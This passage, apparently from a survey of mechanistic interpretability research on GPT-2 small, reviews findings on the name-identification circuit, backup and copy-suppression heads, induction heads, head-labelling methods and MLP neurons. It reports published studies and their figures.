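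Here *P* is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary". *T* is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is for an unrelated name and −1 if it is for "Mary". With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position seems to be relative, because patching from prompts with a longer opening left the lead unchanged, but how the model encodes it is still unknown.

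### How complete the circuit is

Keeping the 26 heads and replacing the outputs of all the others with their averages reduces the lead from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit is 87% faithful. The test leaves the MLP layers intact, so this figure concerns attention heads only. However, a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads had a lead within 0.1 of the full model's, so we can't tell from faithfulness whether a circuit is missing something.

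*Interpretability in the Wild* therefore adds a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit *C* and the full model *M*, and compares the leads *F* that remain:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

If the circuit contains everything that matters, the two should stay close for every choice of *K*. They did for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original lead. One set from this search contains L10H7, L5H5, L2H2 and L4H11. The sets mix heads from several classes, and nobody has explained what they have in common.

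Some heads may be missing from the list. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced the circuit again without ablating anything. They used singular value decomposition to write each attention score as a sum of 64 terms:

8*s*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (**x**ᵢ · **u**ₖ)(**v**ₖ · **x**ⱼ)

The directions **u**ₖ and **v**ₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's query and key weights. For a given pair of tokens, usually no more than 20 terms matter, and often only two or three do. Franco and Crovella then looked for earlier heads that had written along those directions.

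Franco and Crovella's trace broadly agrees with the original circuit, but also includes very active heads that the original study didn't discuss. One is L2H8, which attends to the verb "gave" and feeds into L4H11 and L8H6. When Franco and Crovella removed individual connections, performance nearly always got worse, though their rule for choosing the important terms may let in some noise.

### Backup heads

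When the team removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it as the gap between the expected and the actual damage. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3.

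Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers even in the intact model, two copy both names equally, and two attend more to "John". The team chose the eight using an arbitrary cut-off and did not explain how or why the heads compensate.

Researchers can now identify backup heads more systematically. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much damage ablating a head does, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed. Ablating a backup head should do much more damage in the second case. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss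 of the name movers, not to damage in general.

The cause of that response is only partly known. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found from the weights that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. McDougall and colleagues also deleted the residual stream direction that raises the score of "Mary" from the name movers' output. This hardly changed most of the backup heads, so they must respond to something else in that output, which the researchers couldn't identify.

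*Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that backup heads exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. This is still a guess. These heads may instead have other functions and copy names only incidentally. For example, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that L10H2 matters for copying digits and completing web addresses.

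### Self-matching, later MLP layers and adversarial prompts

A duplicate-token head at the second "John" has to attend to the first one. But any token's closest match is itself, so it is unclear why the head doesn't attend to its own position. Franco and Crovella found that L3H0, a duplicate-token head, uses many more terms than most heads, as one would expect if it compares the tokens' whole identity. This helps explain how it detects a match, but not how it avoids attending to its own position.

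*The Self-Hating Attention Head* explains how a different head, L1H5, avoids attending to itself. This head connects related words such as "cat" and "dog", and its score is approximately symmetric in the two tokens:

score(**x**, **y**) = Σₖ λₖ (**x** · **w**ₖ)(**y** · **w**ₖ)

Some of the λₖ are negative. If **x** and **y** are the same, each of those terms is −|λₖ|(**x** · **w**ₖ)², which can only lower the score, but for two different tokens a term with negative λₖ can raise it.

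However, L1H5's score depends only on which tokens are involved, so it also suppresses earlier copies of a token. A duplicate-token head has to treat the two copies differently. L0H1 is in the first layer, where two copies of "John" differ only in their positional embeddings, so it must use position in some way. L3H0 could also use information that earlier heads have added. It is still not known how either head distinguishes the copies.

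The role of the later MLP layers is also unexplained. The model can still do the task with any one of them removed, but removing all eleven at once puts "John" ahead by 1.1 logits. Each layer may contribute a little, or removing so many may disrupt the attention heads. Franco and Crovella's trace covers only attention heads, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations.

If the circuit relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model predicted "John" over "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A sentence that repeated "John" instead had no such effect. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but the team didn't work out the rest of the mechanism. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*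 later found that the circuit also works on some prompts where the three-step algorithm should fail. This finding partly answers what the team left open, and it means that the algorithm is too simple a description of what the heads do.

### Three heads or two

Claims about circuits usually rest on scores from a limited number of prompts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many interventions it takes to establish such a claim, and whether models that behave alike use the same circuit. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that Stanford trained from different random starting points.

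Their test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. The experimenter takes the outputs of a few heads at the last token of one prompt and inserts them into the other. The intervention succeeds if the model switches its answer. Circuit size is the smallest number of heads for which the intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time.

By this measure, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the five other models needs two. In each of those five, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough. All six models get 98.9% to 99.8% of the prompts right. The count of three doesn't conflict with GPT-2 small's circuit of 26 heads, because the test counts only heads that can switch the answer at the last token. It leaves out the heads that detect the repeated name, because they have already had their effect in the other prompt.

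OpenAI's model was trained on different data and with a different recipe, so the difference between three heads and two may not be due to chance in training. Comparing the five Stanford models with each other is fairer. They all need two heads at a threshold of 90%, but at 95% some need two and others three. In one of them, the number at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed. Some of the variation therefore comes from where the threshold is set.

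He and colleagues also calculated a minimum cost for certifying a claim. Suppose the best set of heads succeeds with probability μ and the threshold is τ. To show that the set exceeds the threshold, with a probability of error of at most α, an experiment needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / *D*, with *D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

For α = 5% and τ = 90%, the minimum is about 180 interventions if the set succeeds 95% of the time, but about 5,200 if it succeeds 91% of the time. The actual procedure needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

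Researchers usually score many candidate sets of heads on one batch of prompts and report the best. This method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. A certificate avoids this error, but it only establishes which heads are enough to switch the answer, not what they compute.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

L10H7, one of the two negative name movers, appears to make the model worse at choosing names. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary text and found that it usually has a more useful role, which they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, so "war" becomes more likely. In the name task, it suppresses the name movers' prediction of "Mary" in the same way, but not strongly enough to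 change the answer.

The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues represented each context token by the first MLP layer's output for that token alone. With **E** for these vectors, **U** for the unembedding, and **W** for the head's combined matrices, they computed two tables that cover every pair of vocabulary entries:

- **U W**ᵒᵛ **E** gives the change in each token's score when the head attends to a certain token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that lose most.
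- **U W**ᵠᵏ **E** gives the head's attention score for each context token when the model is about to predict a certain token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the highest score goes to the token that the model is about to predict.

The choice of **E** is also relevant to the view that the first MLP layer is an extended embedding. When the researchers deleted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after this layer, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't need the original embedding, as that view predicts.

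The best-known number for L10H7 comes from a partial replacement. McDougall and colleagues kept only what copy suppression predicts and replaced the rest of the head's direct effect with its average:

1. Among the earlier tokens, they kept only the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point.
2. From each of these, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the token's own score.

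The model's predictions then moved 23.1% as far from the intact model's as they do under mean ablation, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Copy suppression therefore explains 76.9% of the head's effect on OpenWebText.

That percentage depends on the measure. The explained share is 82% when measured by average loss, which lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but 45% when every change in loss, up or down, counts as an error. The test is also somewhat lenient, because many other heads in the last three layers keep more than half their effect under one restriction or the other. L10H7 does have the highest score when both apply.

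A larger problem is that this test restricts which tokens count but keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test whether we can predict how much attention each token gets. On its own, the first restriction preserves 95.2% of the effect. When McDougall and colleagues instead calculated the attention from how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered only 25%. They raised this to 61% by including related words, such as plurals, and by fitting two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 in total. In the dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, Nanda gives 30–40% for the stricter account, between the two published figures.

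The head's output is fairly well explained, but its attention is not. An important part of the query is orthogonal to the direction of the predicted token, and nobody knows what it represents. It probably doesn't indicate an unrelated function. In 39 of the 57 worst failures of the 61% version, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the calculation had missed a case of copy suppression. The head also suppresses words related to the one it attends to. For example, it can lower the score of "prison" after "prisons".

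It is also unclear why training produces such a head. It could correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or keep the model from being overconfident. McDougall and colleagues found that the head's direct effect does reduce overconfidence, while most other heads increase it.

A third idea is that the head offsets the model's tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using the same embedding table for input and output. This can't fully explain copy suppression, because Pythia models have separate tables and still show a weaker form of it.

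Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair in the name task. When the name movers are removed, L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, so they push less against "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to these two heads.

### Induction heads

L10H7 also works against induction. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, induction heads raise the score of the token that comes next, while L10H7 lowers it more than any other head in the model does. Each induction head uses information from a previous-token head to find the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and copies that token into the prediction.

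*Talking Heads* (2024) examines L4H11 and L5H5 as one such pair. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested induction on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100, so the model couldn't rely on memorised phrases. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the earlier copy of the current one, and both raised the score of the token they attended to.

This test, like *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated text, so a head can pass it and still do other things on other text. In the name circuit, the induction heads attend to "went", but their output signals where "John" first occurred, and the model doesn't predict "went" next. The team also looked for earlier heads that affect these heads' queries and found no significant effect, which is evidence against pointer arithmetic, at least for these heads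 on this task.

Strict induction may explain only a small part of what induction heads do. In the dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, one participant guesses that code for strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of the loss from ablating the heads. Another replies that this fits Redwood Research's causal scrubbing results. Neither names a model, and *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* studies a two-layer model without MLP layers, so the estimate is not a measurement of GPT-2 small. Researchers could test strict induction in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of L5H5 with the rule's prediction on ordinary text and comparing the resulting loss with the loss when the head is ablated.

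If induction heads do more than strict induction, that might help explain why the model has so many of them, a question on Nanda's list. In the dialogue, Nanda mentions several variants, in which a head might require a longer match, choose between two earlier continuations of the same token, or handle words that the tokenizer has split differently.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a difference of this kind between two heads in layer 5. Many of the main features of L5H1 respond only when at least two tokens in a row match, as in "A B C … A B", where C should come next. L5H5 mostly responds to shorter matches. A longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating itself, so it makes sense for the model to treat the two cases differently.

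The comparison covers only one pair of heads and relied on reading the top ten features of each. Other induction heads could have specialities nobody has found, or they could be partly redundant. Ablating them one at a time can't show which is true, because the remaining heads may compensate. Gong and colleagues' method could help. If removing L5H5 makes another induction head much more important on the same text, the two probably overlap.

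## Surveys of all 144 attention heads

The circuits for names and acronyms together contain 29 of the model's 144 heads. The rest may matter just as much on other text, so several research groups have examined every head. They looked at what heads write, where they attend, which connections their weights allow, and how far they depart from their average behaviour.

### Labels from sparse features

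The most detailed labels come from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from 2024. Its team had trained one sparse autoencoder for each attention layer. The autoencoder rewrites the outputs of the layer's twelve heads, 64 numbers each, as a single vector of 768 numbers. Each feature is therefore a direction made of twelve slices, one per head. If **d**ₖ is the slice for head *k*, the head's share of the feature is

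share of head *k* = ‖**d**ₖ‖ / (‖**d**₁‖ + … + ‖**d**₁₂‖)

For each head, Robert Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the largest share, read the passages that activated them most, and noted whether they had a common theme. L8H1 seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text. L7H9 has features for phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" and "in fact". Heads in the first four layers mostly have features for single words and word pairs. The features are most abstract around L9, and by L11 they mostly concern grammar again.

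All ten features seemed related for 14 heads. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, four had two clear themes, and the remaining 118 had more. The team's estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic counts every head except the first 14. If the eight heads also count as having a single role, the figure falls to 85%.

The team calls the method a rough heuristic. Ten features are a small sample, and the share is an imperfect way to rank them. One obvious role can fill all ten places and hide the others, so a common theme is only weak evidence that a head has a single role. L9H0 may be an example. Its ten features all seem to track specific concepts, such as what someone does with their eyes, but it is also one of the backup name movers. The method also misses features that several heads produce together, and it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

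L5 and L6 were among the hardest layers to label, apart from their induction heads. The difficulty may have been in finding a theme shared by the features of one head, rather than in interpreting individual features. In random samples of 30 features per layer, the team could interpret 80% in L5 and 77% in L6, compared with 60% in L8.

### How many roles is too many?

The number of polysemantic heads depends on what counts as one role. All ten features of L5H10 promote words that suit the topic of the text, but some of the topics are unrelated to each other. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic, although one could also call it a general context head.

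In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. One of its heads has three distinct behaviours. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, or a line break and an earlier one. Another head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but it is also active in dialogues and in texts that classify sentiment. These uses involve different features, which are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights turn several of them into similar vectors. Luger and colleagues therefore guess that this head has the single general role of finding content that the model has marked as relevant.

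Nobody seems to have applied this test across GPT-2 small. If the key weights of L5H10 also treat unrelated topics alike, the head has fewer roles than its features suggest. The 90% estimate could then be too high, even though the team presents its count as a lower bound.

Experiments that don't use autoencoders have supported some of the labels. In one, cutting the longer matches that L5H1 responds to down to a single matching token reduced the head's average attention to the induction target from 0.55 to 0.05.

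The original study of the name circuit left open how the model encodes where "John" first occurred. Features in L5 also helped with this question. They respond to a repeated word according to whether it first came before or after "and". The team replaced the outputs of L5 and L6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names, extra text and different distances between the names. When the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of the lead it loses when these outputs are set to zero. It kept about 43% when the replacement outputs came from prompts that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and".

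### Programs that imitate attention patterns

Features mostly describe what a head writes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to predict where each head attends. They recorded attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and gave a language model a summary of each head's strongest weights. For each head, the model wrote a short Python program that takes a sentence and returns a complete table of attention weights. It revised the program once after seeing some of the program's best and worst predictions. The researchers also tested programs written for other heads and kept whichever fitted best.

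They scored the fit by overlap. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the real attention from position *i* to position *j* and *Â*ᵢⱼ is the program's prediction,

overlap = Σ min(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ) / Σ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ)

Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on "cat", while the program puts 100% on the first token. Adding up the smaller value at each token gives 0.8, and adding up the larger gives 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The program gets this fairly high score even though it misses the attention to "cat", which is the only part of the pattern that depends on the text.

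Hayes and colleagues report a mean overlap of 69% for GPT-2 small in their main text and 61% in an appendix. Because the weights at each position add up to 1, the programs put about 82% of the attention in the right place by the first figure and about 76% by the second. For 138 of the 144 heads, the best program was one written for a different head, so the programs seem to be general templates more than discoveries about particular heads.

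Many of the good fits come from heads that mostly attend to the first token. If a head puts 97% of its attention there, a program that always chooses the first token has an overlap of 94%. But such a head may be doing almost nothing, with the first token serving as an attention sink. In that case, we could delete the head with little effect, even though we can predict its attention almost perfectly.

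Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' real attention patterns with the programs' patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16%, or about 0.15 nats, averaged over GPT-2 small and two larger models. Using programs from the wrong category raised perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

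In GPT-2 small, replacing heads with programs also worked better than setting the same heads' outputs to zero, though that is a weak baseline. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing heads and deleting them gave nearly the same accuracy until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs only become useful once the replaced heads include ones that matter for the task. They also report that a substantial fraction of heads have an overlap below 60%.

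Even a perfect program would replace only a head's attention weights, and the head's own value and output matrices would still determine what it writes. For L10H7, by contrast, researchers can predict the output fairly well but not the attention.

### Which heads can affect each other

A head's role also depends on which later components use its output. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for such connections in the weights alone, without running the model on any text. If **W** is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and **R** is the matrix through which another reads from it, their coupling is

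*C* = ‖**RW**‖ / (‖**R**‖ ‖**W**‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling is zero if the reader is insensitive to everything the writer adds, and high if the writer's strongest output directions are the ones the reader amplifies most. For randomly oriented matrices in GPT-2 small, *C*² averages 1/768.

An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. The model has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which makes 28,512 possible channels. About 47% of these have a coupling well above chance, which is too many for that test to identify unusual channels. Wang therefore compared each channel with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. This comparison, designed to keep false positives to about 5%, left 1,051 channels.

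A clustering algorithm then sorted the connected heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that Wang identified as induction heads and two of the three name movers. L4H11 has the strongest coupling to the keys of every induction head. So the weights alone point to connections that other researchers had found by studying particular tasks.

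To test the community, Wang showed the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, and measured how much lower the loss was on the second copy. Ablating all 30 heads, by fixing their outputs at their averages, removed 94.7% of this gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads matched by size and layer. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so Wang argues that the other 25 heads contain redundant mechanisms for induction. A stricter control would ablate the five induction heads together with 25 random heads, because the model may depend more on its remaining heads once the induction heads are gone.

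The map shows which connections the weights allow, but the model may not use all of them. For example, the heads and neurons of every layer are coupled to the token embedding more strongly than expected by chance. But McDougall and colleagues found that later layers don't seem to need the original embedding, so those layers may be reading other information written in the same directions. The roles of the other four communities are also unclear, so we can't yet infer what a head does from its membership in one of them.

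### Departures from average behaviour

Adler and colleagues used a head's average behaviour as a baseline for finding work that depends on context. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they measured *W*ₛₜ, the average attention from token *s* to token *t* when *t* is in the context, and **μ**ₜ, the average vector that the head can copy from *t*. In a given text, their prediction for the head's output at *s* is

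**ẑ** = Σₜ *Â*ₛₜ **μ**ₜ, with *Â*ₛₜ = *W*ₛₜ / Σᵤ *W*ₛᵤ

where both sums run over the tokens present. This is the simple version, in which no token occurs twice. The prediction doesn't use word order or the meaning that a token takes on in its context.

The real output **z** can depart from it in two ways. The head may attend to unusual places, or the tokens it attends to may carry unusual information. If *A*ₛₜ is the real attention and **v**ₜ is the vector actually available at *t*, the departure splits exactly:

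**z** − **ẑ** = Σₜ (*A*ₛₜ − *Â*ₛₜ) **v**ₜ + Σₜ *Â*ₛₜ (**v**ₜ − **μ**ₜ)

These departures matter a great deal on ordinary text. When Adler and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with the average-based predictions on 60 OpenWebText passages, the loss rose by 2.36 nats, nearly as much as the 2.53 nats from shuffling the context.

They then ranked the heads by how far their real outputs departed from the predicted ones. For each current token, they averaged a head's real and predicted outputs separately over many contexts and calculated 1 minus the cosine between the two averages. The top twenty included the five positional heads, three induction heads, and five name movers or backup name movers. The other seven had no established role.

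L6H8, in sixteenth place, is one of them. Adler and colleagues looked at the passages where its output departed furthest from the prediction and found set phrases such as "as … as one can" and "to say the least". They suggest that the head moves content within such phrases. L9H8 seems to move the topic of a document, because its departure decoded to the topic in all eight of the strongest cases. They describe two other heads more loosely. L5H2 seems to deal with expressions of degree or limitation, and L8H3 with lists or parallel constructions.

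These descriptions cover extreme cases, and Adler and colleagues don't claim that they are complete or highly accurate. L6H8 might do something quite different where its departures are smaller. An experimenter could collect many comparative phrases and similar sentences without them, then check whether ablating L6H8 raises the loss mainly in the comparative phrases.

A head near the bottom of the ranking can still depend on context. L2H3 and L2H5, for example, rank low because they attend to the previous token. The average-based prediction is poor for them in any one text, but the errors cancel over many texts, since their average output reflects which tokens usually come before the current one.

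The labels for L2H3 and L2H5 also depend on the method used to assign them. The table compares labels from sparse features with those from attention patterns, weights or interventions.

| Head | Label from sparse features | Label from other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Variants of "of" | Attends to the current token or its copies |
| L0H5 | Repeated tokens | Finds the same token |
| L1H5 | Sequences or related pairs | Connects related words |
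| L1H8 | Long-range context | Writes information about position |
| L2H3 | Phrases after words such as "every" or "after" | Attends to the previous token |
| L2H5 | Phrases after words such as "under" or "between" | Attends to the previous token |
| L4H11 | Previous token | Attends to the previous token |
| L10H10 | Capital letters, with some context | Copies letters into acronyms; backup name mover |

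Two different labels for a head can both be right. For example, if L2H3 copies information from the previous token, its features should depend on whether that token was "every" or "after". The labels for L0H1 and L1H8 are harder to reconcile, and someone who had only the feature labels would probably misjudge both heads.

### Do retrained models have the same heads?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly from different random starting points, including five copies of GPT-2 small's architecture with each of two training methods. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two heads' attention tables, averaged over a set of prompts. They then averaged each head's best-match scores over all the other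 copies.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern. Longer prompts made the heads look less stable. Training with AdamW, which handles weight decay separately from the rest of the update, made heads more stable in the deeper models, with almost no change in perplexity.

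The attention sink may inflate some of these scores. If two heads each put 80% of their attention on the first token and the other 20% on a single token that differs between them, their cosine similarity at that position is 0.94, even though their attention overlaps only on the sink. The comparison also ignores the heads' outputs, so two heads with the same attention pattern could have different roles.

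The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which suggests that different heads can produce similar representations. This fits He and colleagues' finding that models with similar accuracy on the name task can differ in how many heads it takes to switch their answers. A label such as the one for L6H8 may therefore be correct for OpenAI's weights but match no head in another copy of the model. Bali and colleagues also found that unstable heads tend to be more important in later layers than earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

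### A tally of the evidence

The table combines the surveys with the circuit studies. It counts each head once, under the strongest evidence for any of its roles.

| Strongest evidence | Heads |
|---|---|
| A readable rule replaces the whole head on ordinary text | 0 |
| A tested rule accounts for most of what the head writes on ordinary text | 1 |
| Interventions support a role, in a task or in a group of similar heads | 33 |
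| Researchers have read a likely role from the weights | 9 |
| Only a description, or no convincing role | 101 |

The second row contains only L10H7. The 33 heads below it come from the name and acronym circuits and the group of positional heads. The next row contains eight heads in L0 and L1H5. The Python programs don't move any heads up the table, because a high overlap may only show that a head attends to the first token. The community of 30 heads doesn't move any up either, because nobody has tested an individual role for most of its members.

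The tally is generous because evidence for one role is enough to place a head in a row. For example, L10H2 is in the third row as a backup name mover, although it has other, unrelated roles. The last row is very mixed. It includes L5H1 and L7H10, which clearly behave as induction heads, and L6H8, whose label is based on a few striking passages. It also includes L6H2, which has the fourth-largest departure from average behaviour in the model, but Adler and colleagues could not find a convincing role for it.

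## Neurons in the middle and late MLP layers

The ten MLP layers from L2 to L11 contain 30,720 neurons and about 47 million parameters, or 38% of the model's total. Researchers have tested some of these neurons with interventions, but most have at best a short label that nobody has checked.

### How to study a single neuron

Researchers usually begin interpreting a neuron by reading the passages where its activation is highest. This is quick, but the label depends heavily on the reader. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh labelled neuron 2 of layer 11 "general punctuation" and neuron 2460 "content words". About a month later, in *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) labelled the same neurons "clausal continuation" and "relational embedding", and gave "and", "but", "into" and "per" as examples of words they fire on.

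The passages can also suggest the opposite of what a neuron does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that fire far more often when the next token is a year. Their output weights lower the scores of years, but someone reading those passages would probably conclude that the neurons predict years.

A second method is to analyze neurons' input weights. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) searched for sets of vectors whose plain sum points in roughly the same direction as a neuron's input weights. The candidates were token embeddings and the output vectors of earlier heads and neurons. For example, the sum for one L0 neuron includes the embeddings of "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said". For more than 80% of L0's neurons, the cosine between the sum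 and the input weights was at least 0.5. In the middle layers, it reached 0.3 for only 30–50% of neurons, and at a cosine of 0.3 the sum accounts for just 9% of the weights' squared length.

Such a search can also find matches by chance. If the 50,257 token embeddings pointed in random directions, the sum of the 40 closest to any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.6 with that vector. Real embeddings aren't random, so this isn't the right baseline for GPT-2, but it shows that the cosine alone is weak evidence. A match is more convincing when the words in the sum have related meanings, or when an intervention confirms the reading. Knittel and colleagues give one such case from a middle layer, L7, where neuron 1321 seems to combine signals from two L0 neurons, one for words like "bring" and one for words like "relating", and to promote "to" as the next token. Setting its output to zero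 lowered the score of "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

The third method uses a neuron's output weights to see which tokens it directly promotes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) used this to find neurons whose output weights closely match a single token's embedding, then looked for the attention heads that activate them. In GPT-2 large, one head activates a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as".

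Neo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe when each head was active, then to use its description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The descriptions contained some information, but not much. The average score in GPT-2 large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions also did better than a random baseline for the last three layers of GPT-2 small.

Like direct logit attribution, reading the output weights misses effects through later layers, so it works best near the end of the model.

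### Neurons that recur in retrained models

One might expect a neuron with a clear and useful role to appear again when the model is trained from a different random start. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Stanford's retrained models, five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

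Some correlation will turn up by chance in a search over so many neurons. They therefore subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons:

excess correlation of *i* = average over the other four copies of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. By this standard, about 1,530 of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small (4.16%) are universal. The share is only 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. Pythia 160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with similar weights, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know why.

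The universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. The table lists the main families. Its layer numbers are for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, because most of the examples come from that model.

| Family | What the neurons do | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Fire on one word or word piece | First two layers |
| Position | Fire according to the position in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
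| Previous-token | Fire according to the token before, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Fire on negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Context | Fire on a topic or type of text, such as medical abstracts | – |
| Prediction | Raise the scores of a related set of tokens | Second half |
| Suppression | Lower the scores of a related set of tokens | Last few layers |
| Partition | Raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest | Late layers |

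The last three families are defined by output weights and the others by activations, so a neuron can belong to one family of each kind. A few neurons control how much a head attends to the first position. Deleting the contribution of one such neuron in layer 4 from the input of a head in layer 5 reduced that head's attention to the first position and made its output larger. This supports the idea that, at least in GPT-2 medium, the attention sink can switch a head off.

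Many universal neurons have near duplicates. For instance, several neurons may promote years while several others suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that each neuron computes a rough, partly independent estimate of whether a year comes next, and that the sum is more reliable than any single estimate. Alternatively, the apparent duplicates may respond differently to rarer inputs. Few of them have nearly identical weights, which is consistent with both explanations.

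About 96% of the neurons in GPT-2 small have no close counterpart by this measure. They may still be meaningful, because the threshold is arbitrary and the comparison only matches single neurons with single neurons. If three neurons share a job in one copy of the model and five share it in another, there may be no strongly correlated pair even though the two groups do the same thing.

The activations of the other neurons do give some reason for pessimism. A universal neuron is usually off and occasionally very active, as it would be if it detected one specific thing. The inputs to the other neurons mostly follow a bell curve, as they would if each neuron added up many small, unrelated signals. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what the network does.

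Some of the roughly 1,530 universal neurons are also outside the layers that most need explaining. Unigram neurons, the most common type, are mostly in the first two layers. The count also comes from Stanford's models, so it only suggests how many such neurons OpenAI's GPT-2 small might have.

### Comparing years

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses OpenAI's own weights to show how neurons can jointly perform a computation that no single neuron performs. The study gave GPT-2 small the start of sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits years like these into two pieces, so the model has to supply the last two digits, which should be greater than 32.

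They measured success as the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. With *s* for the last two digits of the starting year and *p*(*y*) for the probability of ending *y*,

probability difference = Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* > *s* − Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* ≤ *s*

The model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. Its probabilities jump just after the starting year and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because it has learned roughly how long wars and dynasties last.

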